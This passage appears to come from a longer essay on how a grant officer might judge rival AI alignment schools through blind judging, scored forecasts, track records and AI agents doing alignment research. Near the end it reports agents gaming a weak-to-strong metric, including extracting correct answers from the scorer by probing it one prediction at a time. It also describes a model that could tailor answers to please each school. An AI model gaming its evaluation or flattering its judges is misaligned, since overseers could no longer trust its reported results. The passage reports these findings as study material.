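Both schools should judge the same answers, and the AI should not know which school will read them. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) describes a language model that impersonated groups of physicists and philosophers of science after being told little more than their discipline and career stage. Its answers differed from those of the real groups by only 8 to 9% on average. A model that can do this could pass with both schools by giving theorists the answers they like and interpretability researchers the opposite answers.

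After the first stage of single answers, the judges would spend weeks raising objections, changing assumptions or asking for experiments, and each participant would have to revise their work in response. This would show whether the AI changed its mind for good reasons, gave way to whoever pushed hardest, or went in circles, as the philosopher complained. The AI should also have to turn its best idea into a detailed plan, since Zhong and colleagues found that models have less trouble choosing a direction than working out how to pursue it.

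The officer would need several judges from each school, because experts often disagree. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing pieces of AI-generated research agreed only 58% of the time. She should also report each school's marks separately.

Finally, she could secretly enter a second chatbot told to defend an assumption that both schools reject. If the judges gave it high marks too, their praise for the first would be very weak evidence of its expertise.

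## Scoring researchers on predictions that can be checked

Goldman examines five sources of evidence and thinks the last, track records, may be the best one a novice has. His example is an astronomer who predicts an eclipse. A novice cannot check the calculation, but she can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day.

The grant officer could use the same idea to build a credential that neither school controls. Before a laboratory tests whether an interpretability tool can find a flaw planted in a model, both of her applicants would write down how likely they think the tool is to succeed. They would do the same for other experiments and for near-term events, such as the release of a model with a particular dangerous ability. AI systems could make predictions too. The officer would then score the predictions against the results, whereas she had no answer key when she compared reviewers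 with each other.

### How to score a probability

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in 1950 for weather forecasts. If *p* is the probability a forecaster gives to an event, and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

$$\text{Brier score} = (p - o)^2$$

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

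The Brier score rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*, the score she should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

Her report affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when she reports exactly what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Simpler rules can fail to be proper. If the officer scored people by the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect a score of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so she would do better to exaggerate.

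The logarithmic score, which is also proper, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1% and 0.1% have nearly the same Brier scores (0.980 and 0.998), but with logarithms to base 2, the first loses 6.6 bits and the second loses 10. The logarithmic score therefore suits forecasts of rare disasters, where 1% and 0.1% call for different policies. However, a forecaster who gave the event zero loses infinitely many bits, so one careless zero will ruin a record. The logarithmic score also fits Bayes's theorem, because the difference between two people's scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

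Both rules encourage honesty only if forecasters want a good average score. If twenty similar researchers compete for one grant and the best score wins, a researcher who thinks an outcome is 70% likely may gain by writing 95%, because the exaggeration might put him first when an honest answer would leave him in the middle. The officer should therefore treat scores as evidence about each person and avoid giving all the funding to the top scorer.

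### Two forecasts of a gold medal

In November 2021 Paul Christiano argued about the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They looked for a question they disagreed about and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave less than an 8% chance to an AI winning at least one gold medal from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

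In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal level on the International Math Olympiad. It worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no internet (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky's side had won.

If we take Christiano's forecast as 8% and Yudkowsky's as 16%, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view, which is one bit of evidence in his favour. Had no AI won gold, the result would have favoured Christiano by 92 to 84, a factor of only 1.1. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Yudkowsky gets 0.71 and Christiano 0.85, both much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%.

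Even the factor of 2 depends on which version of Christiano's forecast is scored. Before he looked up the problems and medal thresholds, he had given less than 4% to an AI reaching this level by the end of 2025. On the page of the betting market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he asked to be judged on his later, more precise version. With the earlier figure, the factor would be 4.

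The result is weak evidence about either man's wider views. Christiano called his forecast a test of an intuition about a field he had never worked in, and noted that he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A reader who replied to his post thought that doubling Yudkowsky's relative credibility was far too much and suggested raising it by about 5%. That seems more reasonable, since neither man had studied the question for long. Christiano did write down beforehand what he would learn from losing, and the officer could ask every forecaster to do the same. For example, he said he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", in which AI suddenly becomes far more capable, from 30% to perhaps 50%.

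### How many questions it takes

One question cannot separate good forecasters from lucky ones. Say the officer wants to detect an average difference of 0.02 between two people's Brier scores, and that the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. She accepts a 5% chance of seeing a difference where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real one. These choices give the two constants in the formula, 1.96 and 0.84:

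$$n = \left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84) \times 0.15}{0.02}\right)^2 = 21^2 \approx 440$$

*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that, on the same questions, an elite group's median forecast had a Brier score of 0.111 and the general public's had a score of 0.145. Detecting that gap of 0.034 would take about 150 questions, while detecting a gap of 0.01 would take more than 1,700.

The formula assumes the questions are independent. Twenty questions about benchmark scores for the same new model are closer to one independent question than to twenty, because a forecaster who overestimates the model will probably get most of them wrong.

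### What forecasters' records have shown

Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to wonder what "expert" meant in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed about how the cold war was going and what would happen next. Tetlock asked 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living to put probabilities on future events, and collected more than 80,000 estimates over two decades. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) he reported that these experts did little better than chance on average, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that recent trends would continue. Well-known experts tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who drew on many. Both findings should worry an officer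 who is inclined to trust the most famous member of a tightly knit school.

Tetlock then helped run a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence services, starting in 2011. His team called the top 2% of its volunteers "superforecasters", and most of them stayed accurate in later years, which is good evidence of skill. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, has since said it has no data on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual intelligence analyst, although popular accounts often claim that superforecasters outdid professional analysts.

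Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, explain why experience makes some people skilled and others merely confident. They began as opponents, because Kahneman had studied experts' errors and Klein had studied firefighters and nurses with excellent intuition. They came to agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. A person's surroundings must be regular enough for some cues to predict what happens next, and the person must have practised with prompt, clear feedback. Nurses in intensive care can learn to recognise an infection in a premature baby before blood tests confirm it. Long-range political forecasters meet neither condition. Kahneman and Klein also warn that professionals can be skilled at one part of their job and unskilled at another without knowing where their skill ends.

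An interpretability researcher who runs experiments every week meets both conditions when she predicts next week's result. Nobody meets them when predicting how a superintelligent system would behave, so the officer needs to know whether researchers who predict their experiments accurately also tend to have good judgement about superintelligent systems.

The best direct evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions about periods ranging from a couple of years to the rest of the century. By 2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of them. Its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Across questions on three AI benchmarks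 and the International Mathematical Olympiad, specialists had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters 9.7%. For AI reaching gold-medal level at the Olympiad, the probabilities were 8.6% and 2.3%.

The superforecasters did better on other questions, such as the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the specialists expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Superforecasters seem to have expected less change, which made them more accurate where technology moved slowly and less accurate where it moved fast. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

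The Institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of the danger to humanity by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the people who worried most about AI had forecast short-run events about as accurately as those who worried least. The officer therefore can't settle the dispute about risk by finding out who forecasts better. But 38 questions are a weak test and could easily have missed a modest link between accuracy and views on risk. On the assumptions used above, they would reliably detect an average difference between two forecasters only if it was about 0.07 or more, which is twice the gap between the elite group and the public.

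More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Specialists put the probability at 9% and superforecasters at 1%. The organisers had to rely on one man's opinion because nobody agrees on a test for such intelligence, and the grant officer has the same problem on a larger scale.

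Later panels collect evidence faster. The Institute now puts monthly questions to the same computer scientists, economists and technologists, as *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) explains. Ordinary surveys of AI researchers are hard to learn from because different people answer each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2061 to 2047 between two surveys, and that it is unclear whether the respondents had learned something or were keeping to an old habit of placing it 15 to 25 years away. One round of the Institute's panel asked about AI's effect on AI research itself, which matters to several of the disputes between alignment schools. In June 2026 the Institute published the panel's first updates to a forecast from its opening round in 2025.

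A repeated panel lets the officer see who changes their mind at the right time as well as who is right. But at ten questions a month, a panel would need more than three and a half years to reach 440 questions, even if all of them had prompt answers.

### AI systems as forecasters

An AI can answer 440 questions in an afternoon, so it could build a track record much faster than a person. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early test, BrainBench, which shows two versions of a neuroscience paper's abstract, one real and one with the findings altered. Language models that are now obsolete picked the real version 81% of the time on average, while 171 human experts did so 63% of the time.

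*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) describes a later test, in which human experts and a language model predicted which of two competing AI research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. The model was GPT-4.1, with extra training and a tool for looking up earlier papers. On questions about language processing, it chose correctly 64% of the time, while the experts got 49%, no better than guessing. The model also got 64% on unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

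The human score may be more useful to the officer. If specialists cannot tell which of two ordinary machine-learning ideas will work, she should not put much trust in an applicant's confidence about his own idea. But both tests required a choice between two options rather than a probability, and neither covered alignment.

AI systems have probably caught up with the best human forecasters on general questions about world events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests this by asking only about events that have not happened yet, so that models cannot have read the answers. In October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that superforecasters were still modestly ahead. By July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported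 that the gap had probably closed.

A separate contest on the forecasting site Metaculus had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. In the summer 2026 contest, four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI.

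Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the claim that models match superforecasters on ForecastBench compares new models with forecasts that superforecasters made in July 2024, mostly working alone. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the objection is fair. The Metaculus contest largely avoids the problem because it used live opponents. *AI Forecasting in 2026* questions studies that test models on questions already settled, such as the one in *AIA Forecaster*, because the answers can leak into what a model reads.

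Prediction scores can also reward copying, a weakness that any credential for researchers based on them would share. For some questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current betting-market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters and found none that had reliably beaten the price. A forecaster who knew nothing could therefore have earned an excellent score by copying the price. The officer should compare each researcher's predictions with whatever forecast was already public and give credit only for doing better.

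AI progress is also the subject on which good forecasters do worst. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. An excellent record on elections and oil prices is therefore poor evidence of good judgement about AI.

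### When both schools expect the same result

One possible objection to the whole proposal is that rival schools seldom disagree about anything the officer can check soon. Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding even the Olympiad to bet on. Yudkowsky had named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within four years at some point before the end of the world. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth, but could not find terms under which Yudkowsky, if he won, would be paid much before the world ended.

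The mathematics of the Brier score supports the critic. If one forecaster's probabilities are exactly right and another's are off by *d*, the first formula for expected scores implies that the second forecaster will do worse by *d*² on average. For events with roughly even chances, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about *d*. Telling the two forecasters apart then takes about (2.8/*d*)² questions.

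| Typical gap between the two forecasts | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 30 percentage points | 87 |
| 14 percentage points | 400 |
| 5 percentage points | 3,136 |
| 2 percentage points | 19,600 |

The estimate of 440 questions therefore applies to people who typically differ by about 14 points. If the interpretability researcher and the theorist differ by 2 points on most experiments, no realistic number of experiments will show which of them predicts better.

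The officer could collect many candidate questions, ask both schools for forecasts, and score only the questions on which the schools differ widely. This would work if such questions exist. When the Forecasting Research Institute's worried specialists and sceptics looked for them, they expected even one of the best questions they found to narrow their disagreement only slightly. Scores could still help compare researchers within a school, who share a theory but differ in how carefully they apply it.

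### Who chooses the questions

The choice of which predictions to grade can also affect who scores well. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades what it calls the loudest predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of them had a verdict, and only the one about an Olympiad gold medal had come true. The failures included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are mostly bold ones, so a list of them will contain many that failed. Someone who read this list would conclude that people expect too much of AI, the opposite of what they would conclude from the Persuasion Tournament's AI questions.

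A large and varied list does not entirely solve the problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The platforms' probabilities generally matched how often things happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. A forecaster with a good average score could also be biased in important areas.

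Each school could nominate half the questions, with the list fixed before anyone makes a forecast. The officer could report each half's scores separately. If the theorist did better even on his rivals' questions, they would find that hard to dismiss. But neither school can nominate a question about superintelligence that will have an answer in time for the officer's decision. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to this subject, because feedback is slow and short-run proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find.

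### Predicting results and finding directions

A researcher can score well on predictions without being good at research. If one new method in ten works, a researcher who gives every method a 10% chance of working will have an average Brier score of 0.09, which looks impressive but shows no ability to tell the methods apart. The officer can correct for this by comparing his score with the score from always predicting 10%. Even with this correction, a researcher may be excellent at judging other people's experiments and never think of a good one.

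The skills do overlap, since researchers have to choose which of their ideas to pursue, and someone who can tell which of two ideas will work wastes less time on bad ones. Wen and colleagues' system did this better than chance, but it learned to predict benchmark results. A theorist who thinks such benchmarks are irrelevant to alignment would say that the system had learned to choose efficiently among ideas that don't help with alignment.

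A forecaster can also reason well and get the date wrong. The most influential forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, centred its estimate for human-level AI on the 2050s, which now seems far too late. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that events have mostly supported Cotra on the assumptions critics challenged, so an officer who scored only the date would have missed the report's strengths.

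The officer most wants a different kind of forecast, one of how much closer the world would be to safe AI if she funded the theorist instead of his rival. Alexander distinguishes conditional forecasts, about what will happen if some event occurs, from causal ones, about what difference the event itself makes. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Specialists he spoke to thought the systems were still behind superforecasters.

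Causal forecasts are harder to score, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. The Institute is studying them with *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on. The officer can't replay a grant, but she could approximate this by choosing at random among applicants she rates equally and asking forecasters to predict how the funded projects will turn out.

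### How a good record can mislead

Philosophers often assume that track records would identify the experts if outsiders could see and understand them. Huang tested this in *Track Records* with a computer model in which simulated scientists try to estimate how often a biased coin lands heads. Each scientist tosses the coin once a round, forms an opinion with more or less care, and predicts the next toss. Everyone can see everyone else's complete and accurate record.

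In one version, the scientists ignore each other's opinions, and good records become a strong sign of accurate beliefs. In another, they adjust their beliefs towards those of the colleagues with the best records. This makes their beliefs less accurate on average, and being widely trusted becomes a much weaker sign of being right.

Huang traces this to luck. After a few tosses, some scientists have good records by chance, and the others start copying them. Opinions converge before there is enough evidence to show who deserves attention. After that, everyone makes nearly the same predictions, so it is no longer possible to tell the scientists apart by their records. Accuracy improved greatly when the scientists waited for 50 tosses before listening to anyone. It improved less when half of them chose their advisers at random.

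Real scientists share data and arguments as well as conclusions, and Huang describes a similar model by Bruner and Holman in which people learned more slowly whom to consult and did well. Still, Huang's warning applies to a field with few scored predictions. After the Olympiad, for example, researchers might start to defer to Yudkowsky because of one success, and the officer would then learn less about their own judgement from their later forecasts. The officer could reduce this danger by collecting sealed forecasts before researchers see each other's, and by ignoring the scores until there are enough of them. Waiting is the better of Huang's two remedies, but an officer with a deadline may not have time for it.

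### A forecast revised in public

The AI Futures Project has a serious public record. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario with many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group had predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, but the best result was 74.5%. It had also predicted that OpenAI's annual revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion.

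The group then revised its dates three times in 2026. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead made their dates slightly earlier and said they felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

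A much larger change came less than three months later. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4%. All of them now think an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had previously expected it soonest, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

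On the logarithmic score, giving 4% to something that happens carries a penalty of 4.6 bits, more than four times the difference between Yudkowsky's and Christiano's scores. But METR's figure is an estimate, and METR would not be surprised if the true rate were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, so this question has no clear answer, unlike the Olympiad question. People who publish dozens of forecasts will also sometimes see events happen that they gave a 4% chance.

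The pattern of revisions is also some evidence. A forecaster who expects to move her date earlier should move it now, so good forecasters should revise in each direction about equally often. Three revisions in the same direction would happen by chance about a quarter of the time. They are only a slight sign that the group was too slow to update, especially since its revisions before 2026 had made its dates later.

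The officer should score each forecast over the whole time it stood, so that nobody gains much by correcting a date just before the answer is known. The group could have avoided this embarrassment by giving no numbers, as most researchers do. If she rated it below people with no record, she would discourage others from making predictions.

Lifland and colleagues also write that AI companies are not on track to align the kind of system they now expect in 2027. A theorist and an interpretability researcher might both accept that but disagree about what would put the companies on track. The group's record of predicting dates, revenue and benchmark scores doesn't help the officer decide between them.

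## Carrying credibility over from fields where success can be checked

The grant officer knows some statistics, so she can check part of what each applicant writes. Suppose the theorist's latest paper includes a survey of trained models, and she finds that he has calculated the margins of error correctly and admitted that one of his samples is too small to draw conclusions from. This gives her some reason to trust him on matters she can't check, such as whether his theorems apply to future AI systems. People often reason this way, but the inference is only as good as the connection between the skill they can check and the one they can't. The same limit applies when people infer that an AI system is likely to have good judgement about alignment because it solves famous mathematical problems.

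### Trusting people where you cannot check them

In 1993 the philosopher Philip Kitcher distinguished two ways of judging how much to rely on a scientist. In direct calibration, you compare the scientist's claims with your own views on the same subject and see how often he seems to be right. In indirect calibration, you rely on the opinions of people you have already calibrated. The officer calibrates the theorist directly when she checks his statistics. She calibrates a machine-learning researcher indirectly when she trusts him because a statistician whose work she has checked recommends him.

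Indirect calibration works well in Nguyen's example of particle physics because nuclear engineers use the physicists' results. If the physics were badly wrong, reactors would fail. No machine that people can observe depends on alignment researchers being right about superintelligence.

Nguyen's "Blind Spot" case also lacks such a link. A man relies on his friend Jed to tell him what is racially insensitive, and gives up his idea for a Day of the Dead costume because Jed objects to it. He can't see the problem himself, and his only basis for trusting Jed is Jed's good record on other moral questions.

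That record would look the same even if Jed were wrong about race. Nguyen finds it plausible that the man is right to trust Jed, and takes this as a sign that the parts of morality are connected. The officer's inference about the theorist is shakier, because statistics and the behaviour of superintelligent systems have less in common than two moral questions do. She would do better to check skills closer to the one she needs from him, such as noticing hidden assumptions in arguments she can follow.

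### Eminent people outside their field

*Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne, 2019) collects cases where this kind of trust went wrong. Trespassers are competent in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack the evidence or the skills. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and for his campaign against nuclear weapons, later asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When medical researchers ran studies and did not find these benefits, Pauling accused them of fraud and carelessness. Companies that made vitamin C tablets paid for his campaign to promote the vitamin.

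Ballantyne's other examples are harder to judge. Philosophers of religion, including atheists, complain that the biologist Richard Dawkins attacks arguments nobody makes. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson has called philosophy "useless", apparently without knowing much about it. These complaints may well be fair, but they come from members of the fields being criticized, who would probably complain either way. We can be confident that Pauling was wrong because medicine can test claims in trials. On a cognitive island, outsiders could not tell whether the trespasser or the field was mistaken.

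The famous failures are also weak evidence of how often trespassers fail. The physicist Luis Alvarez worked with his son, a geologist, on the theory that an asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs, and most specialists now accept it. Ballantyne uses the cause of this extinction as an example of a "hybridized" question, one that needs evidence or skills from several fields. Whether a trained network will deceive its supervisors is also a hybridized question, because answering it takes experiments on networks and arguments about how agents pursue goals. Both of the officer's applicants may therefore be trespassing when they answer it with confidence.

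A trespasser might defend himself by saying that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this defence from people who dismiss astrology, but warns that calling a field worthless is much easier than reliably recognising that it is. The interpretability researcher and the theorist each say something similar about the other's work. By Ballantyne's standard, each would have to make a serious effort to learn what the other's field contains before dismissing it.

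Ballantyne expects trespassers to argue more often that their skills transfer. He describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at an underwater target. The researchers first explained to some of the boys how water bends light. When the depth of the target changed, these boys needed fewer shots to hit it than the others. Skills can therefore transfer, at least between two versions of the same task a short time apart. But even a trespasser whose skills transfer lacks the other field's evidence. Ballantyne also cites psychological research to explain why people often believe their skills have transferred when they haven't.

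Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think trespassers can defend themselves more often than most philosophers allow, provided they also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A physicist entering medicine can meet this condition by taking the results of clinical trials seriously. The condition is harder to meet in alignment, because the schools disagree about who deserves deference.

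### How much skill carries over

A simple model puts numbers on the inference. Suppose skill in each of two fields follows a bell curve, and that the correlation between them is *ρ*, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. If someone is *z* standard deviations above the mean in the checkable field, then in the other field

$$\text{expected skill} = \rho z, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$$

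The table applies this to someone 3 standard deviations above the mean in the checkable field, a level that about one person in 740 reaches.

| Correlation | Expected skill in the other field | Chance of being below average there | Chance of being in the top 2.3% there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 17% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 4% | 28% |
| 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.2% | 56% |

With a correlation of 0.7, the officer could be almost certain that this person is better than average in the second field. With a correlation of 0.3, about one such star in six is worse than average there, so the credential is still evidence of ability, but weak evidence. If the officer compares the star with someone only 1 standard deviation above the mean in the first field, the star will be the better of the two in the second field about 67% of the time at a correlation of 0.3 and about 92% of the time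 at 0.7.

Evidence weakens quickly as a chain of inference gets longer. If skill at statistics correlates at 0.7 with skill at machine-learning experiments, which correlates at 0.7 with judgement about superintelligence, then skill at statistics correlates with that judgement at only 0.49, assuming there is no other connection between them. The model also assumes that everyone has studied both fields. A trespasser who hasn't read the second field's evidence will probably do worse than the table predicts.

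Intensive training in the checkable field can lower the correlation between skill in the two fields. Suppose skill in each field is the sum of general judgement, which helps in both, and specialised techniques, which help in only one. If general judgement accounts for 70% of the variance in each field, the correlation is 0.7. Some people then train intensively for the first field's tests, until people differ 3.3 times as much in their specialised techniques as before. This quadruples the total variance in the first field and halves the correlation to 0.35. The tests have become a poorer guide to general judgement, even though nobody's judgement has got worse. Someone 3 standard deviations above the mean in the first field should now be only about 1 above it in the second.

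To measure the real correlation, the officer would need scores for the same people in both fields, but each school of alignment research would score people differently. Theorists value proofs, so their ratings of alignment researchers might correlate with mathematical skill at 0.6, while interpretability researchers' ratings might correlate at only 0.1. She could measure both figures precisely and still not know how closely mathematical skill correlates with being right about alignment. She can measure correlations between two fields that have clear answers, but these may not apply to a third field that has none. The best forecasters of world events, for example, have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

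### What a record in mathematics is worth

AI systems now have a strong record in mathematics, where success can be checked. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

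On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof.

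These results are very good evidence that AI systems can construct long, original arguments that hold together. This ability would be useful in alignment, where proving the theorist's theorems is a crisp task. An AI might find a gap in one of his proofs, or prove a stronger theorem. The officer could accept that help without trusting the system's judgement, because somebody could check the proof.

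But the theorist also has to decide which theorems would matter if they were true, and whether his definition of an agent fits the systems companies will build. The mathematical record provides much less evidence about these judgments. In the October release, the model worked on problems it had been given and succeeded on only about 9% of them. It may have known when it had failed on the rest, but a count of successes doesn't show whether it did.

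The withdrawals reflect well on mathematics, because the sign error came to light within a day. Only three of the 722 papers were withdrawn, though that was just the first day's count, and more than half the papers had no computer-checkable proof. An alignment paper that wrongly assumed a test measured honesty could go uncorrected for years. The officer therefore cannot infer a low error rate in alignment from a low one in mathematics, because mathematicians' methods of finding errors helped keep theirs low.

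Mathematicians also disagree about what a record of solving problems shows. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

The officer should be careful about applying a correlation found in human mathematicians to AI systems. In people, mathematical skill may go with good judgement elsewhere because both depend on general intelligence and a similar education. A developer can train an AI system on huge numbers of problems with checkable answers, which may be an extreme case of the specialised training that lowered the correlation in the model above. Such training might also improve reasoning in general, so the correlation could be lower or higher for AI systems than for people.

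### AI agents as alignment researchers

A closer credential would be success at alignment research itself. In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. It resembles the problem that people would face in supervising an AI smarter than themselves. Their measure was the "performance gap recovered":

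$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{weak teacher's score}}{\text{student's score if trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and training on the correct answers would have brought the student to 80%, then the PGR is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. Their work took 800 hours of agent time in total and cost about $18,000.

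The gap between 0.23 and 0.97 is hard to dismiss, but the comparison favours the agents. Two people can work little more than 100 hours in a week, and these two were adjusting known methods instead of inventing new ones. The agents could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, which let them adapt their methods to the test.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how well the agents' ideas worked outside the original setting. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, where it did about twice as well as the best human-adjusted method. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on programming. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' leading ideas on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. They tried only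 a simple version, so better results may be possible.

The agents also gamed the measure in ways none of the researchers had predicted. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and chose that answer. In programming, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although the task was to find out how well the student could learn from its teacher. Some agents extracted the correct answers from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. A limit on submissions stopped this only when it was very strict. Anthropic says its researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

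A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, covered more of the field, with ten known faults that included deception, flattery of users and obedience to hidden instructions. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model.

The study ran three to five tests per fault and measured how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score each method closed. It combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed none of the gap on one test would score zero overall, even if it did well on the others. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

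For comparison, 28 safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for dealing with seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, probably because the researchers could not revise their ideas. Luck will also have inflated the scores of the agents' winning methods, since each was the best of roughly 150. But other agents that started from the human ideas and could improve them did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

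For each fault, the agents' best methods also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and they mostly beat it in conversations of one to five turns designed to provoke the fault. This is good evidence that the improvements were real. However, the methods may also have made the models worse at following instructions. The retrained models' instruction-following scores were lower for all ten faults, and for five of them the score fell by 9.5 to 12 points. The check on general abilities did not catch this because it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

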